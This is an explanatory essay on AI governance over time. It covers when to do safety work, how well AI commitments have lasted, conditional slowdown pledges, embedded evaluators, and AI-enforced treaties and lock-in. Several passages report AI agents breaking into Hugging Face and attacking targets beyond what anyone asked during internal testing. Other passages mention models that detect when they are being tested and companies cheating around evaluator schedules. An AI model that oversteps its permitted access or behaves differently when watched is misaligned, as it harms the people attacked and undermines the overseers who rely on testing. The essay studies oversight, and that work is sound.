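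Even 2050 is within the expected lifetime of most people now alive, so the later forecasts extend the problem across more new governments than new generations. Generational differences matter more if the experts are wrong by several decades, or if people make irreversible choices in the next few years.

### What governments and companies can put off

Safety research is easy to postpone because the engineers who could do it can also build a better product. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that in late 2026 Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and planned to add more than 100 others. The company had also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, which suggests that a successful firm can leave much of this work undone.

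Governments can also delay acquiring the legal capacity to intervene. To stop a dangerous training run, a government needs a statute, inspectors who understand the technology and a way to locate the run. A government without these may need years to get them. Like skipping the search for asteroids, this neglect leaves later governments with the same choices but less time.

Other choices reduce the options left to successors. Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), nobody can recall the copies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a slower loss of options (based on work by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues), in which officials and firms hand one task after another to AI systems that do it better. Each step looks sensible, but people end up with little influence over their own governments and economies. Grey and Segerie (2025) point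 out in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that a catastrophe from which humanity cannot recover also removes the chance to learn from the mistake. In such cases the present generation takes the benefit and passes on a burden, as in the worked example of pollution.

### The case for waiting

Early work can be wasted if people don't yet understand the danger. Amodei thinks the 2023 proposals to pause AI made little sense, because models then could not deceive people or carry out attacks in any serious way. He compares studying them to learn about dangerous AI to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now favours slowing down because researchers can learn what goes wrong by studying current models.

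AI may also take over much of the safety work. Suppose human researchers produce 1 unit of it a year, and in five years AI systems will produce 20 units a year. Those systems would then match five years of human work in three months. The same reasoning applies to drug discovery, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives as a case where it makes sense to wait. Some people extend it to nearly everything, arguing that AI far more capable than humans can solve the remaining problems if it is aligned, meaning that it pursues the aims people intended, and that those problems won't matter if it isn't.

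The paper replies that some problems will arrive before more capable AI can help with them. A group that wants to seize power could use moderately capable AI to take control of a country, and it would then control the more capable systems that came later. Three months can also be a long time. If technical progress speeds up tenfold, three months would bring as much change as two and a half years do today, and the work could determine whether a safeguard is ready just before a danger or just after it.

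Some opportunities also close early. The Outer Space Treaty has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged, so rules that diplomats write now for autonomous weapons may still apply when armies can build far more of them. Treaties take years to negotiate, and faster machines would not necessarily make people agree sooner.

One of these opportunities exists only while neither side knows who will win. The United States and China could agree that whichever first builds vastly superior AI will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Suppose each has an even chance of winning, the deal would leave the loser 20% of the world's power, and each country values power by its square root, so each additional share matters less than the one before. Without a deal, each country's expected value is 0.5 × √1 = 0.5. With one, it is 0.5 × √0.8 + 0.5 × √0.2, or about 0.67, so both should sign today.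 But once one side has won, honouring the deal would reduce the value of its position from 1 to about 0.89, and it would have no reason to do so.

This is a severe case of time inconsistency, because the country that must keep the promise would by then be the strongest in the world. The argument shows why both countries might want an early deal, but such a deal would achieve little unless something can make the winner keep it.

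The case for waiting is therefore strongest for research that machines will soon do much faster and that nobody needs before then. It is weakest for laws and treaties, which take a fixed number of years however good the technology becomes. The paper recommends little early work on nanotechnology, which it predicts will arrive late.

### How well commitments have lasted

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required companies to tell the government when they trained very large models and to share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. He needed nobody's consent, and because he had promised the revocation during his campaign, it probably won him more support than it lost. The institute that the government had set up to test models survived under a new name, perhaps because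 companies and officials found it useful.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety policies stating which risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. Several more companies joined later. But each company sets its own limits and can rewrite them, and no outside body can penalise it.

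Anthropic had made a similar promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but dropped it in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The promise had become hard to keep just as competition grew fiercer, which is when a safety commitment matters most.

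In November, however, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from that month to January, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. Such voluntary restraint may be good for safety, but rivals and governments cannot plan around it because it may end without notice. Diario TI notes that Amodei presents the new measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

The European Union's AI Act is much harder to change. The European Commission must propose any amendment, and the European Parliament and a qualified majority of national governments must accept it. Even so, a package of amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring were due to start. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new start dates as December 2027 and August 2028. The package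 also tightened the law by banning AI-made sexual images of children and some other intimate imagery. Duties that have not started are easy to postpone because few people benefit from them yet.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the president and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, has no legal force. Its signatories pledged to have internal controls and an outside auditor or evaluator. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) notes that nobody had settled who would pay the evaluators, how much they could see or whom they would report to.

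State laws may prove more durable. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. California will require cameras and phones first produced from 2028 to offer a hidden label in their pictures, so that people can tell real pictures from fakes. If one state repealed its law, a company operating nationwide would still have to obey similar laws in other states.

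The federal government is the main threat to state AI laws. Congress can override them, though in July 2025 the Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI rules by 99 votes to one. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge some of the laws in court. Amodei wants any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could still go further (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

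| Commitment | Who can reverse it | Likely cost of doing so |
|---|---|---|
| **American executive order, 2023** | A later president, alone | Very low, as the revocation showed |
| **Seoul commitments, 2024** | Each company, by changing its own limits | Bad publicity |
| **Anthropic's pause pledge** | The company | Bad publicity and unhappy staff |
| **European high-risk duties** | The EU's institutions together | Months of negotiation |
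| **White House accord, 2026** | Each signatory | Bad publicity, and perhaps an annoyed president |
| **New York's RAISE Act** | The state legislature, Congress or a court | A public vote or a lawsuit |

A law that is hard to repeal can still be ineffective. A $3 million fine is small compared with the value of being first with a better model. Mowshowitz also says that Anthropic wrote one safety document to satisfy a Californian law and kept another as its real policy, and he fears that less scrupulous companies could comply with such laws only on paper. But a state can sue, as California did when it took OpenAI to court in November 2026, and the state's attorney general described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

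In his Verfassungsblog post, Perez suggests that constitutional entrenchment may be the wrong tool for digital risks, including AI. One likely reason is that a constitution binds a state, while the people who create these risks work for private companies and can sometimes move the work abroad.

### Promises that depend on rivals or thresholds

A company that slows down alone loses customers and may not make the world safer, since a less careful rival can take its place. It can avoid this with a conditional commitment, which binds it only if its rivals do the same or some event occurs, such as a model reaching a given level of ability.

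Suppose two companies each gain nothing if both race and 4 if both slow down, because slowing down makes a disaster less likely. A company that secretly races while the other slows gains 7. Each promises to slow for as long as the other does, and inspectors have a chance *q* of catching a cheat in time for the other to resume racing, which leaves both with nothing. Cheating then gains a company 7 × (1 − *q*) on average, and keeping the promise gains it 4, so the promise holds if *q* is greater than 3/7, or about 43%. Catching a cheat after it has built up a lead doesn't count towards *q*.

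An open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026, and in September Amodei used the phrase for a three-step plan. First, every leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with employee-like access. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree to limit the pace of development. Third, the governments of those countries would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what other companies did, but the other two steps depend on its rivals.

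This order makes sense because evaluators inside each company would let the others trust a joint slowdown. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same access, and Elon Musk of xAI replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

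The international condition looks the furthest from being met. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei thinks a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and that he wants tighter controls on chip sales to China. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to curb China's development. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". If a commitment requires everyone to join, any one party can stop it from starting.

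Some critics distrust the proposal because of who made it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous but asks whether the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. The leading company has the most to gain from an agreement that keeps every company in its current position. This is a reason to let someone else write the terms, but it doesn't show that slowing down is a mistake.

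By 30 November Amodei was asking for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for it, two of them conditional. Under one, regulators could block a model that passed a certain level of ability unless safety had improved to match. Diario TI notes that the essay gives no figures for these thresholds and would have a qualified agency set them. That leaves the most contentious decision to an agency that future governments will appoint and fund.

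The other proposal is meant to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successor without human involvement. For 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model, a company would not be allowed to use it to develop the next model, except for safety work. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that once AI can improve itself, it will need six more generations of models to reach the critical level. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk. The proposed law might therefore be enough by Amodei's standard, but Anthropic's experiment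 falls well short. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time.

A waiting period is easier to check than a promise to be careful because it has a start and an end, but somebody must still decide which models are capable enough to trigger it. The exception for safety work is harder to police. An engineer who uses the new model to find out why its predecessor made mistakes may make the next model both safer and more capable.

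### What evaluators have been able to check

Testing a finished model shortly before release cannot verify commitments like these. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons. The most serious harm may come while a company is using a model internally, long before release. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use, and some models can tell when someone is testing them. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, concludes that evaluators need the same access as employees. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to be such an evaluator, but the events of July support its argument, since the agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing.

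The companies began bargaining over the terms almost at once. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, although each had publicly promised them editorial independence. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their own conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it would redact only confidential information.

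Ten days later Anthropic began giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, what it called employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish the results and that evaluators should not own shares in the company. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast because AI was helping build them. Anyone trying to enforce a speed limit would need this kind of figure.

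OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, with four groups of assessors. Apollo would send six people for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. METR would examine one very large training run, and Goodfire would work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that the company can choose which employees the assessors speak to, and that METR's task is narrower than the one it had proposed.

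An outside researcher told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors also cannot read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

The assessors did win one useful right. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo can publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work. It cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal, so readers will at least know where the gaps are.

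Employees may be reluctant to speak to assessors in any case. OpenAI fired three employees in October, and two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC reports that the company said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, colleagues may conclude that talking to an evaluator is risky.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the White House accord but not Altman's pledge, and notes that OpenAI cited the accord without mentioning the pledge. The accord may therefore have unintentionally allowed a company that made a strong promise to retreat to a weaker one that its rivals also signed, and still say it is keeping its word.

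These pilots would be poor at checking a slowdown, which none of them aims to do. If a company cheated in one random week and left no trace, assessors who were present for six weeks of the year would have about a 12% chance of noticing, and assessors who stayed four months about 33%. Both are below the 43% needed in the example. A company that knew their schedule could cheat after they had gone. Real cheating would leave records, and assessors who could read them would do much better, so access to code and training logs may matter more than the number of days on site. A company can also decline to invite assessors back, and only a law could prevent that.

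### How AI could enforce a promise

AI might become a commitment device. Perez's self-executing contract could move money but could not make a minister obey. A capable AI system could do much more of what officials do, such as inspecting a factory, judging whether an unfamiliar activity breaks a treaty, and shutting down the machines if it does. If a government relied on such systems to run its power stations and police, it could no longer count on loyal officials to help it break its commitments.

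Inspection is the most practical use. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI negotiators could look at both sides' secrets, report only the deal they had reached and forget the rest. Companies limit what human evaluators can see for fear that their secrets will reach competitors. An AI inspector with the same ability could read everything and report only whether the company had kept its promise, which would remove much of that fear. The paper gives biological weapons as a case where nearly every large country would prefer a ban but none can verify that the others are complying.

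Current AI systems are not reliable enough to act as inspectors. Outside researchers investigating the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote that the results were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as Mother Jones reports. Both sides would also have to believe that the inspector was not secretly working for the other, so they would need to solve the alignment problem before they could use AI to enforce an AI safety agreement. A narrow device could come sooner, such as a chip that will not operate in a training run above an agreed size unless both governments have approved the run.

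### How a rule could become permanent

An enforcer that nobody can bribe or outlast would also keep a bad rule in force. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman examined how far this could go in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022). By artificial general intelligence they mean AI that can do the work people do, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Constitutions drift because the people who wrote them die and later people read them differently. A digital mind need not die, and an institution could store its founders' aims in one and consult it whenever a new case arose.
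2. Computers can keep exact copies of such a mind in many places and correct any copy that has changed.
3. AI systems could also replace the soldiers and officials whose disobedience has brought down governments in the past.
4. An institution with this machinery and no serious military rival could therefore pursue the same aims for millions of years, and perhaps far longer.

The second step makes the original much more likely to survive. If each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in any year, a single copy will almost certainly change within 1,000 years. With five copies that fail independently, and an annual check in which the majority corrects the rest, the chance that most copies are corrupted in the same year is about 1 in 100,000. The original then has a 99% chance of lasting 1,000 years.

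That result depends heavily on the five copies failing independently. If a hidden flaw has even a 0.1% chance each year of affecting all five at once, the chance of lasting 1,000 years falls to about 36%. Copies of one program share their flaws, so a shared flaw seems the likelier way for such an institution to fail. The argument also assumes that people can give an AI system a lasting aim, but OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Finnveden and his colleagues claim only that lock-in would be feasible with advanced AI, not that it is likely or desirable.

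Later writers have looked more at how value lock-in, the freezing of today's moral and political views, might happen. Grey and Segerie class it as a systemic risk, which means that it could happen without any single AI system misbehaving. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* focuses more on people, since whoever first controls the most capable systems could keep that control permanently. It also raises an opposite worry, that competition will erode things people value without anyone choosing to give them up. Refusing all binding rules would not address that second danger.

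The paper proposes one commitment that guards against both. Countries would agree, at least for a time, not to send probes to settle other star systems until many countries approved. The rule would hold back whoever was ahead and leave the eventual decision to people who know more. A commitment to prevent an irreversible step is easier to justify than a commitment to take one.

An AI enforcer has to include a way to end the agreement before anyone switches it on. The promise would be worthless if either party could release itself, but two governments could each hold half of a key, so that they could leave only together. Each could then rely on the other, and their successors could end a rule that no longer served either country. This design would not protect citizens if both governments liked the rule and used the enforcer to stay in power. An expiry date would help those citizens if the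 system could not extend it and people could still run the power stations after the system switched off.
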